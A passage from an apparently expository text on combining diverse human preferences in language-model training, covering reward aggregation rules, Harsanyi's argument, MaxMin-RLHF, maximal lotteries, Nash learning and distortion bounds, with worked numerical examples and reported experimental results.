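Adding 5 to one group's rewards fits the choices equally well, but it can reverse how the product and the minimum rank responses. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, a combining rule that ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. That excludes both the product and the minimum. They recommend equal weights for everyone, arguing that unequal ones need a strong justification.

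Their proof assumes that everyone's choices follow the same sigmoid, so that only the zero point of each person's reward scale is uncertain. If comparison sharpness differs between people, the unit is uncertain too, and the mean also changes, as the last row shows. Suppose there are equal numbers of experts and casual raters, and the experts prefer A by 1 unit while the casual raters prefer B by 1 unit. If the experts have a sharpness of 2 and the casual raters 0.5, the experts pick A 88% of the time and the casual raters pick B 62% of the time. Because the experts choose more consistently, their fitted gap is +2, compared with −0.5 for the casual raters, so A leads by 0.75 on average when the true average is zero.

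Developers can rescale everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1, but that is also a decision about whose preferences count. If A and B are the only responses, the gaps in the 80/20 population become −1 and +1, so the mean is −0.6 and the method amounts to a majority vote. With more responses, the result also depends on how strongly people feel about the others. If the majority's rewards span 2 units across all responses and the minority's span 12, the gaps become −0.5 and +0.5 and B wins. If the majority's rewards instead span 10 units because they feel strongly about a third response, and the minority's still span 12, the majority's gap shrinks to −0.1 and A wins by 0.02.

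Ge and colleagues instead represent each person's preferences as a vector of feature weights and scale every vector to the same length. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) sets the scale during policy training, by computing each response's advantage relative to the rewards of its own preference group. All these conventions keep a group from dominating just because its reward model produces large numbers, but they also reduce the influence of people who have more at stake.

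### Harsanyi's argument for the mean

Harsanyi's theorem gives a reason to prefer the mean even when the scales are known. It assumes that individuals and society follow expected-utility theory, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. These assumptions are easy to apply here because a policy is a lottery over responses.

Let $y''$ be the mirror image of $y'$, with 1 for the people who get 3 from $y'$ and 3 for those who get 1. A fair coin toss between $y'$ and $y''$ gives everyone an expected utility of 2, the same as $y$. Everyone is therefore indifferent between the toss and $y$, so society must be too. If $W$ is society's utility function,

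$$\tfrac12 W(y') + \tfrac12 W(y'') = W(y)$$

If society treats the two halves alike, $W(y') = W(y'')$, and both must equal $W(y)$. These assumptions therefore allow only the tie that the mean produces. Similarly, in the general proof, society's evaluation can depend only on individual expected utilities, and it must be linear in them because expected values are linear in probabilities. The evaluation is therefore a weighted sum of those utilities.

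Supporters of the minimum have to reject one of the assumptions, and the order of aggregation determines which. Taking the minimum for each response and then averaging over the coin toss gives the toss a value of 1, although everyone considers it as good as $y$, which has a value of 2. Averaging over the toss first and then taking the minimum gives the toss a value of 2, although each of its two outcomes is worth 1. This second order breaks the rule that society values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes.

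The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that society may be right to break that rule. Tossing a coin between $y'$ and $y''$ gives both halves a chance, which seems fairer than choosing $y'$ outright, but Harsanyi's assumptions make the toss and the outright choice equally good. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem describe which gambles people would accept and needn't measure how well off they are. The fitted rewards in preference training are even further from measuring that, because they reflect how consistently someone picks a response and involve no gambles.

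The mean also places no limit on inequality. It gives $y$ the same score as a response worth 100 to half the people and −96 to the other half. Ge and colleagues describe a compromise that subtracts $\alpha$ times the standard deviation of people's utilities from the mean, where $\alpha$ sets the aversion to inequality. Under this rule, $y$ scores 2, $y'$ scores $2-\alpha$, and the response with utilities of 100 and −96 scores $2-98\alpha$.

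### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2024, uses the minimum. Its objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r_g$ is group $g$'s reward. At each step the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy towards that group's reward. The minimum comes after the averages over prompts and responses, so a group can do terribly on one topic without attracting an update. If one group gets 0 on medical questions and 10 on an equal number of other questions, its average is 5, and a group that gets 4 on everything has priority.

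In a small test, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write film reviews. Simulated raters who preferred positive reviews supplied 80% of the comparisons, and raters who preferred short ones supplied 20%. Training on one pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced positive, short ones. A review can easily be both, so the groups' preferences didn't really conflict in this test.

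The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 simulating the users and judging the results. As the ratio of majority to minority users rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a pooled reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70.4% to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing. The trained policies then had these win rates against the original model, as judged by the minority's preferences:

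| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, 10:1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| Pooled reward, 1:1 | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| MaxMin | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |

Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning MaxMin's rewards from an even mix of users, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row. Balancing the data alone gives 46% to 80% of MaxMin's improvement over the 10:1 row. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so MaxMin's remaining lead of 2 to 8 points could be due to chance.

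Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested what happens when the worst-off group is also small. Their alternative adds a layer of features that all groups share, so the majority's comparisons help to estimate the minority's reward. The minority's particular mix of those features still has to come from its own data. They simulated the groups again, on film reviews and on school maths problems where the majority liked brief solutions and the minority liked detailed ones. The table gives the minority's average score:

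| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared features | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

MaxMin with the true rewards scores about 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths, so bad reward estimates hurt the minority a lot. Sharing features helps most when the minority is tiny. On maths, it does worse than separate models once the minority supplies 15% of the data, presumably because the shared features then distort a reward that the minority's own data could have estimated. MaxMin's maths score is lower when the minority supplies 5% of the data than when it supplies 1%, which suggests that training runs vary considerably.

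*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) separates groups only at the reward stage, using controlled data and fixed clusters. Its method, PA-RLHF, raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. These results support fitting separate rewards, but they don't test a policy trained on those rewards.

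### How the minimum can give one group control

The minimum doesn't depend on group size. Suppose response A gives 10 to 99% of people and 2 to the remaining 1%, while B gives everyone 3. The mean is 9.92 for A and 3 for B, but maximizing the minimum selects B. An egalitarian may accept that if a score of 2 means serious harm, but it is much harder to accept if the 2 is an estimation error, or if an arbitrary offset in the 1%'s reward model makes their scores low.

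Estimation errors matter more as the number of groups grows, because the lowest estimate tends to fall further below its true value. If 10 groups are equally well off and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the lowest estimate is on average 1.5 units too low. With 100 groups, it is 2.5 units too low. Training then concentrates on the group whose reward is most underestimated. Mukherjee and colleagues also derive how much data is enough to identify the worst-off group. They measure the gap between two groups by the difference in how spread out their ideal policies are. When that gap is small, halving it multiplies the amount of data by about 16.

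If we measure each group's loss relative to its favourite response, the result no longer depends on where each group's reward scale has its zero. In the example with $y$ and $y'$, each response gives half of the people 1 unit less reward than their favourite would, so the largest loss is 1 either way and the two responses tie. The egalitarian argument for $y$ therefore depends on knowing that a reward of 1 is a low level of well-being, which comparisons between responses can't establish.

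Other methods minimise the worst group's prediction loss. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* describes one such method, called GRPO (unrelated to group relative policy optimisation). The logistic loss depends only on differences in reward, so this also avoids the problem of where to set the reward's zero point, but it can let the noisiest group determine the result. Suppose one group picks A over B 98% of the time and another chooses at random. The random group's loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the shared reward gap between A and B is zero. A zero gap therefore minimises the worst-group loss, and the model learns nothing from the group with a clear preference.

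### Targeting average reward directly

Shirali and colleagues conclude that a single policy should maximise the average reward across people, and that this requires information about who gave which label. They add that the choice of aggregation is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

They then ask whether a method like DPO could reach this target without training reward models. It can if one person of every type labels each pair and the developers keep only the unanimous labels. The sigmoid satisfies $\sigma(t)/\sigma(-t) = e^{t}$, so

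$$\frac{P(\text{all pick A})}{P(\text{all pick B})} = \prod_i \frac{\sigma(\Delta_i)}{\sigma(-\Delta_i)} = \exp\Big(\sum_i \Delta_i\Big)$$

The log-odds among unanimous panels equal the sum of the members' utility differences, and dividing by the panel size gives the average. For the 80/20 population, take panels of five, with four members at −1 and one at +6. The sum is 2 and the average is 0.4, which matches the population average. But only about 0.6% of panels are unanimous, and the method discards the rest.

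Shirali and colleagues consider losses that depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the trained and reference policies assign to them. They prove that if there are more than three types of user and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, any such loss that reaches the right policy with unlimited data must discard all panels that disagree. In their experiment with simulated preferences about length, the unanimous-label loss raised the trained policy's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. Drawing labels until all types agree would be expensive with real people.

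In practice, they suggest fitting a reward for each type, averaging the rewards, relabeling the comparisons with the average, and then running DPO. This uses all the data but requires training and storing several reward models.

A correct average reward can still produce a policy that favours the majority. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the reference policy in the KL penalty may lean towards majority behaviour. If the reference policy writes A once for every 99 times it writes B, an average reward gap of 0.4 in A's favour, with $\gamma$ at 0.1, multiplies A's odds by 55, but the trained policy still writes A only 36% of the time. The paper therefore uses separate reference models for the majority and the minority.

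### What a second comparison reveals

Grouping people requires several choices from each person, though even two can help. One comparison per person couldn't distinguish the 80/20 population from one in which everyone prefers B by 0.345 units. If each person judges the pair twice, independently, the chance that a randomly chosen person picks A both times is 25.7% in the 80/20 population and 17.2% in the uniform one. A person's two answers agree more often when the disagreement is between people, because each person tends to stick to their own view.

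Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. They train a model to predict how often the same person picks particular responses in two comparisons, use it to estimate the variance of people's utility differences, and add the Taylor expansion's variance term to the loss. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise that the best policy avoided, and the corrected version moved towards the best policy. The correction relies on people's utility differences being moderate. In the 80/20 population, the true variance is 7.84, but the formula estimates about 1.5 even when given the correct average difference.

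Ge and colleagues prove a stronger result. In their model a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, all lists of weights have length 1, people always pick the response they value more, and developers can generate a pair that differs in any combination of features. One comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the highest average utility, which seems to contradict the earlier impossibility results. The assumption about length explains why it doesn't. If $\theta$ is a person's list of weights and developers choose the feature difference $q$ uniformly from all directions, then

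$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{sign}(\theta\cdot q)\,q\big] = c\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}$$

for a constant $c$. The answers reveal the direction of a person's preferences but not their strength. Averaging over people gives the average utility only because the model has already declared everyone's preferences equally strong.

Even under that assumption, one comparison per person can't show how unequal the outcomes are. Suppose one population cares only about detail, with half wanting more and half wanting less, and another cares only about formality and is split the same way. Any single question that separates people divides both populations 50–50. Now ask each person to choose between a formal, detailed answer and an informal, brief one, and then between an informal, detailed answer and a formal, brief one. People who care about detail pick the detailed answer twice or the brief answer twice,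 while people who care about formality pick one of each. Developers can then tell whether a very detailed answer would upset half their users or none. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of preferences, which makes it possible to account for inequality as well as the mean when optimising.

A single comparison also works if people answer only when their preference is strong. But the proof assumes everyone has the same cut-off for "strong", so it fails if someone calls every preference strong.

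Halpern and colleagues list other kinds of feedback that can help, including asking people to choose the best of three responses and measuring how long they take to answer. Response time can indicate how strong a preference is. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between people from disagreement that arises when a forced choice hides ties. If half of the raters pick A only because the form has no "no preference" option, fitting a separate reward to them would wrongly treat them as a group that prefers A.

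### Giving people different answers

Developers don't need to combine rewards if they can give each user a different response. Half the people get $y'$, which they value at 3, and the other half get $y$, which they value at 2. This raises the mean to 2.5 and the product to 6 while keeping the minimum at 2, which no single response can do.

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that this is how developers should handle most disagreement. A novice and an expert who want different explanations aren't in conflict, and a model trained on the average of their preferences may suit neither. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text tasks. To address cost, Gârbacea points to small add-on modules for each user and a system that serves thousands of these modules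 from one graphics processor.

Critics worry that a model with a detailed profile of its user could tailor manipulation to that person's weaknesses, keep confirming what they already believe, or infer their health and politics from harmless-looking preferences. Millions of differently behaving assistants would also be harder to audit. Gârbacea acknowledges these risks but replies that a model trained on averages also pushes people towards one set of norms. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which style, tone and level of detail can vary freely, value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy and protection against harm to others stay the same for everyone.

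The proposal works well for style, where one user's answer doesn't affect other users. It would also help the students in the Pell Grant example if the assistant knows their income, which not everyone will want to reveal. It helps much less when an answer affects third parties. If a user wants help writing an angry public post about a neighbour, the reply affects the neighbour, who has no profile in the system. Gârbacea would set the limits for such cases through public deliberation that people can contest, so people who disagree would still have to agree on one rule.

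## Combining rewards, policies or pairwise votes

A developer who has fitted a separate reward for each group needs one policy for everyone. They can average the rewards and train one policy on the average, or train a policy for each group and average the policies. The two methods give different results because a policy's probabilities depend on the exponential of the rewards.

### Averaging before or after the exponential

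Suppose group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the population and has reward $r_g$. Its own optimal policy is $\pi_g(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r_g(y)/\gamma)$. Raise each group's policy to the power of its share and multiply the results, and the exponents add up:

$$\prod_g \pi_g(y)^{w_g} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_g w_g\,r_g(y)\Big)$$

The right side is the optimal policy for the average reward. Averaging rewards therefore gives a geometric mean of the groups' policies, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Averaging the policies themselves gives the ordinary mean, $\sum_g w_g\,\pi_g(y)$. This is a mixture, equivalent to drawing a group at random for each response and using that group's policy.

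In the 80/20 population, with a uniform reference policy and $\gamma = 0.1$, the majority's policy produces A about once in 22,000 responses, and the minority's produces it almost every time. The mixture of the two policies produces A 20% of the time. The geometric mean averages their log-odds for A, which are −10 for the majority and +60 for the minority, giving 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 60 = 4.

| What developers average | A's probability at γ = 0.1 | A's probability at γ = 1 |
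|---|---|---|
| Choices, before fitting one reward | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| The groups' policies | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| The groups' rewards | 0.98 | 0.60 |

The mixture limits the influence of strong preferences, much as a win rate does. A group's policy can't give a response a probability above 100%, so the mixture would still produce A 20% of the time if the minority preferred it by 60 units instead of 6. This helps when nobody knows how to compare people's units, because tripling one group's rewards hardly changes a policy whose probabilities are already near 0 or 1. If each person counts as a group, the mixture becomes random dictatorship as $\gamma$ approaches zero. This rule picks a person at random and gives everyone that person's favourite. Nobody can gain by lying about their preferences under it.

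In this example, pooling the choices and mixing the policies give the same result at $\gamma = 1$. Comparison sharpness is also 1, so each group's policy produces A exactly as often as the group's members pick it. The mixture therefore produces A at its overall win rate, and so does the pooled fit when there are only two responses. With three responses, the two methods give different results. In the earlier example with three types of reader and short, medium and long summaries, at $\gamma = 1$ the pooled fit produces medium summaries 34% of the time, compared with 22% for the mixture and 26% for the average reward.

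### Compromise or taking turns

Suppose two groups of equal size assign rewards to three responses. The first group gives X a reward of 1 and Y a reward of 0, and the second does the reverse. Both give Z, a compromise, 0.9. With a uniform reference policy and $\gamma = 0.1$, a policy trained on the average reward produces Z 96% of the time. An equal mixture of policies trained separately on each group's reward produces X and Y 37% of the time each and Z only 27%, because each group's reward is slightly higher for its favourite than for the compromise. Both groups do worse under the mixture, with an average reward of 0.61 instead of 0.89.

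If Z were worth only 0.3, a policy trained on the average reward would also split most of its choices between X and Y, choosing each 47% of the time. So the choice between averaging rewards and mixing policies matters most when a good compromise exists.

Turn-taking, or sampling from a mixture, can be valuable in its own right. Halpern and colleagues say it can keep a model from recycling a few high-reward responses, which is particularly useful in creative work. They also describe how to build a mixture without sorting people into groups, by fitting a small set of reward functions whose combined choices match the observed win rates.

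Tossing a coin between X and Y can also be fairer, as Peter Diamond's argument suggests, but only before the draw. Afterwards, one group has 1 and the other has 0. Suppose Z is worth 0.45 to everyone. Someone who cares about fair chances prefers the toss, which has an expected value of 0.5 for each group, while someone who cares about fair outcomes prefers Z.

A language model repeats the draw for every response, which narrows the gap between the two views. Someone who asks 100 questions of this kind gets their favourite about 50 times, so fair chances become roughly fair outcomes. Repetition doesn't help when someone asks a question only once. For example, a student may ask just once how to pay for college, and a mixture weighted by group size would leave most low-income students unaware of the Pell Grant.

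A policy trained on the average reward can also split its responses evenly between X and Y, but only if their average rewards happen to tie and the reference policy happens to produce both equally often. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the estimated average reward turns the even split into 73 to 27. The mixture's split depends on the groups' sizes, so the same error has little effect on it.

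### Cycles and the margin game

Another approach uses win rates instead of rewards. Its main advantage is that win rates can represent patterns that no reward can. If a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Each person's ranking is consistent, but a reward that matched the majorities would have to satisfy $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible.

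Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with just three raters, the probability of at least one cycle in the majority preferences approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Many of these cycles don't affect which response should come first, because one response still beats every other by a majority (a Condorcet winner).

When a cycle includes the leading responses, reward training still has to rank them. In the example with equal thirds, all three Borda scores tie. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, point out that randomness in training would probably give one response a slightly higher reward, and the policy would then favour it arbitrarily. They propose using maximal lotteries, a voting rule whose result is a probability distribution over responses. Germain Kreweras introduced the rule in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in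 1984.

The rule starts from the margin by which people prefer one response to another:

$$M(y,z) = P(y\succ z) - P(z\succ y)$$

Two players each choose a distribution over responses, and the first player's payoff is the expected margin of their response over the other player's. A maximal lottery is a distribution $p^*$ that does not lose on average to any other distribution $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*,\,z\sim q}\big[M(y,z)\big] \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } q$$

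Such a distribution always exists because the game is symmetric, so neither player has an advantage. It is the strategy both players use in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by switching.

The 23 voters from the first section's table form a cycle in which A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. Their maximal lottery is A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. The calculation below, in votes, confirms that no response beats it:

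| Opponent | Expected margin of the lottery |
|---|---|
| A | 7/11 × (−1) + 1/11 × 7 = 0 |
| B | 3/11 × 1 + 1/11 × (−3) = 0 |
| C | 3/11 × (−7) + 7/11 × 3 = 0 |

In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets 64%, largely because A, which beats B, loses heavily to C. C wins the Borda count but has a probability of only 9%.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always selects it. In the 60/40 population from the paraphrase example, A beats both B and its paraphrase C, so the lottery selects A every time, although B has the highest Borda score. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the same pattern of preferences to argue against reward training.

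Maximal lotteries also handle near-duplicates poorly. Halpern and colleagues report that adding an exact copy of a response does not affect the lottery, but adding a near-copy can, however similar the two responses are.

### One game or one per prompt

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) plays the margin game between policies. Let $P_x(\pi\succ\pi')$ be the probability that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$ on prompt $x$. The target is

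$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[P_x(\pi\succ\pi')\big]$$

Nobody can solve this game exactly for open-ended text, so developers approximate the equilibrium through self-play, in which the policy trains against responses from its own earlier versions. They also subtract a KL penalty from each player's payoff.

The formula averages over prompts before it solves the game. If a policy can choose its response to each prompt independently, this gives the same result as solving a separate game for every prompt, because both players can optimize for each prompt separately. A model with shared parameters can't always choose its responses independently, and then averaging first can create a cycle even when people agree.

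Suppose a policy has to use the same mix of three styles on every prompt, and three kinds of prompt are equally common. Everyone ranks the styles A, B, C on the first kind, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. Solving the game for each kind of prompt separately would give everyone their favourite style every time. In the game averaged over prompts, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1, so the best shared policy uses each style a third of the time. This cycle comes entirely from differences between prompts, since everyone agrees on the ranking for each one.

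Averaging also lets a large margin on some prompts outweigh small opposing margins on others. If everyone prefers A to B on one kind of prompt and 60% prefer B to A on another, the margins for A are 1 and −0.2. A shared policy would write A for both kinds if the first makes up more than a sixth of the prompts.

Real models fall between these extremes because they can adapt to the prompt, but not perfectly. A KL limit can also link prompts if it applies to the average over prompts, since moving further from the reference on one prompt then leaves less room to move on another. A KL penalty with a fixed weight does not link prompts in this way.

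### Measuring the loss of average utility

Win rates can't identify the response with the highest average utility, but a method might still get reasonably close. Gölz and colleagues measure how close with distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method achieves. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone has the same comparison sharpness $\beta$, and that people choose with Bradley–Terry noise. If method $f$ produces the policy $\pi_{f,n}$ from the comparisons of $n$ people, its distortion is

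$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{\mathcal{U},\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\,\tau}\;\limsup_{n\to\infty}\;\frac{\max_{\pi:\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\tau} W(\pi)}{\mathbb{E}\big[W(\pi_{f,n})\big]}$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the population's distribution of utilities, $W$ is average utility and $\tau$ is the KL limit. A distortion of 2 guarantees at least half the best average utility any policy could reach within the same limit. Taking $n \to \infty$ removes sampling error, so the remaining loss comes from the method and the kind of data.

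The bounds depend on one function of comparison sharpness:

$$\Lambda(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

$\Lambda$ is close to 1 when $\beta$ is small and close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. If people pick a response worth 0 over one worth 1 in 1% of comparisons, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and $\Lambda$ is 2.34.

| Setting | RLHF and DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
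| No KL limit | At most Λ(β)²; at least about β when β is large | Λ(β) |
| With a KL limit | At least exponential in β | Λ(β) |
| Correlated pairs, even without a KL limit | Unbounded for every β | Λ(β) |

Gölz and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee less than $\Lambda(\beta)$ from one comparison per person, so Nash learning has the best possible guarantee in every row. At $\beta = 4.6$ without a KL limit, their formulas put the worst case for reward training between about 3.1 and 5.5.

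These results are much better than the classical ones for perfectly reliable voters. Gölz and colleagues note that in the classical setting Borda's distortion is infinite, and even randomised rules do worse as the number of options grows. With Bradley–Terry noise, the number of options doesn't matter, because people's mistakes carry some information about how much they care.

### Replacing the sigmoid with straight lines

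The proof for Nash learning gets around the problem of order by replacing the sigmoid with a linear bound, since averaging before or after a linear function gives the same answer. On the positive side, the sigmoid lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope 1/4. Between $-\beta$ and 0, it lies below the straight line that joins its values at those two points. That line's slope is

$$\ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}$$

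which is less than 1/4. For utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, the two lines together give

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\big(\tfrac14 u - \ell v\big)$$

Averaging both sides over people turns the left into a win rate and the right into a combination of average utilities:

$$P(y\succ z) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\big(\tfrac14 W(y) - \ell\,W(z)\big)$$

Now compare the Nash policy $\pi_N$ with the policy $\pi^*$ that has the highest average utility within the KL limit. The Nash policy doesn't lose to any allowed opponent, so it wins at least half of its comparisons with $\pi^*$. The left side is then at least zero, and

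$$\frac{W(\pi^*)}{W(\pi_N)} \;\le\; \frac{1/4}{\ell} = \Lambda(\beta)$$

The ratio of the two slopes measures how far the sigmoid bends away from a straight line. The argument only requires the allowed policies to form a closed convex set, so it also works for other ways of keeping a policy near the reference. Borda compares each response with a random opponent instead of directly with the best policy, so its proof has to use the bound twice, which gives an upper bound of $\Lambda(\beta)^2$.

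Gölz and colleagues show that no method can do better by constructing a population whose comparisons contain no information. Suppose there are many responses and $\beta$ is 4.6. One response, $a$, is valued at 1 by 2.3% of people, who value everything else at 0. The rest value $a$ at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The average utility of $a$ is then 0.0229, which is 2.34 times the 0.0098 of the others, but every response wins half of its comparisons with every other. The comparisons would look the same if a different response had the highest average utility, so a method can only guess which one does, and with enough responses it almost always guesses wrong.

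If each person makes several comparisons, a method could identify $a$ from patterns in their answers. But the lower bound still applies to methods that avoid responses which lose to every other response by a majority, including reward training and Nash learning. More comparisons per person therefore help only if the method uses the fact that the same person made them.

### When reward training does much worse

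The exponential lower bound comes from a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and the responses that the model writes. In an example with $\beta = 10$ and three responses, a minority of 0.045% assigns utility 1 to $b$ and 0 to the other two. Everyone else assigns 1 to $c$, 0.1 to $a$ and 0 to $b$. The average utility of $a$ is about 220 times that of $b$.

If nearly all comparisons involve $c$, the majority's preference for $a$ over $b$ hardly affects the Borda scores. The majority rates both far below $c$, where the sigmoid is almost flat, so it picks $a$ over $c$ about 0.012% of the time and $b$ over $c$ about 0.005%. The minority picks $b$ over $c$ practically every time, which gives $b$ the higher Borda score as long as $a$ and $b$ together make up fewer than one in 1,600 of the sampled responses.

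This matters only if the policy can't write $c$, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. Suppose the reference policy writes $a$ and $b$ equally often and almost never writes $c$. Within the KL limit, training can shift probability freely between $a$ and $b$ but can't raise the probability of $c$ by much. It therefore moves the policy to $b$, while Nash learning is guaranteed to reach a fifth of the best average utility.

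Oko, Ulichney and colleagues prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch is the cause. When rewards in RLHF are capped, distortion grows roughly as $\beta B$ over a representative range of KL weights, where $B$ bounds the log-ratio between probabilities under the comparison data and the reference policy. If the two distributions are the same, the distortion is at most proportional to $\beta$, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

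Developers can keep the distributions close by collecting comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train. Reusing comparisons of another model's responses is riskier. This result considerably weakens the case against reward training, because the disastrous examples depend on a choice developers control.

A separate problem arises when pairs are correlated, meaning that the choice of one response affects which response it is compared with. Gölz and colleagues construct a chain of responses in which each narrowly beats the one before it but has a lower average utility. Suppose $\beta$ is 4.6 and the first response is worth 0.33 to each of three equal groups. The second is worth 0 to one group and 0.49 to the other two. It wins 50.7% of comparisons, although the average utility falls from 0.333 to 0.326, because the sigmoid shrinks the first group's large loss more than the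 others' smaller gains. Further steps of the same kind bring the average arbitrarily close to zero.

If raters compare almost only neighbours in the chain, the fitted rewards rise at every step and the policy produces the last and worst response. Nash learning avoids this because its policy must also match or beat the first response in a direct comparison. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about LM Arena, which compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

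### An optimal guarantee and the wrong answer

In the 80/20 population, A has the higher average utility but wins only 41.5% of comparisons, so B is the Condorcet winner. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning therefore never produces A. Reward training without a penalty never produces A either, so Nash learning does no better here, even though it has the best possible guarantee.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only a share of the best average utility. Suppose each person's less-preferred response has a utility of 0, so that B is worth 1 to the majority and A is worth 6 to the minority. A's average is 1.2 and B's is 0.8, so choosing B reduces average utility by a factor of 1.5. Dividing all utilities by 6 to fit them between 0 and 1 raises comparison sharpness from 1 to 6, and $\Lambda(6)$ is 3.01, so the loss is well within the guarantee.

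Always writing A would be riskier, because the same win rate could come from the population in which everyone prefers B by 0.345 units. If A is worth nothing to them, they get no value and the ratio is infinite. Writing A a quarter of the time would limit the loss to a factor of 1.33 in either population, compared with a possible 1.5 under Nash learning. So Nash learning's guarantee is optimal only for the worst case across all populations, not for every set of win rates.

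The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale, unlike the ranking of responses by average utility. If both responses were worth 3 units more to everyone, the averages would be 4.2 and 3.8, and choosing B would reduce average utility by a factor of only 1.11. The difference between the averages would still be 0.4.

A guarantee for the whole population also doesn't extend to each person in it. Under Nash learning, the minority gets 0 when it could have had 6. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses this for models that have some information about their users, such as their settings or saved instructions. Its method learns one policy that can respond differently to different groups. The policy matches the bound $\Lambda(\beta)$ within every group at once, compared with the best single distribution of responses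 for that group.

Overlapping groups make this difficult because a user can belong to several but receives only one response. Having a separate policy for every combination of $K$ groups could require $2^K$ policies. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep a distribution of responses for each group, combine the distributions for the groups a user belongs to, and update them after that user's single comparison. The amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

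If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the 80/20 population, the minority would get A and the majority B if the model could tell the two groups apart. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured utility with held-out ratings. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning.

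## Combining several objectives or reward models

Suppose three raters judge whether a response is helpful and whether it is safe, and the developers want to keep it only if it is both:

| Rater | Helpful | Safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the developers take a majority vote on each criterion, they accept the response, because two of the three raters call it helpful and two call it safe. If each rater instead judges the whole response and the developers count those verdicts, the response loses two to one.

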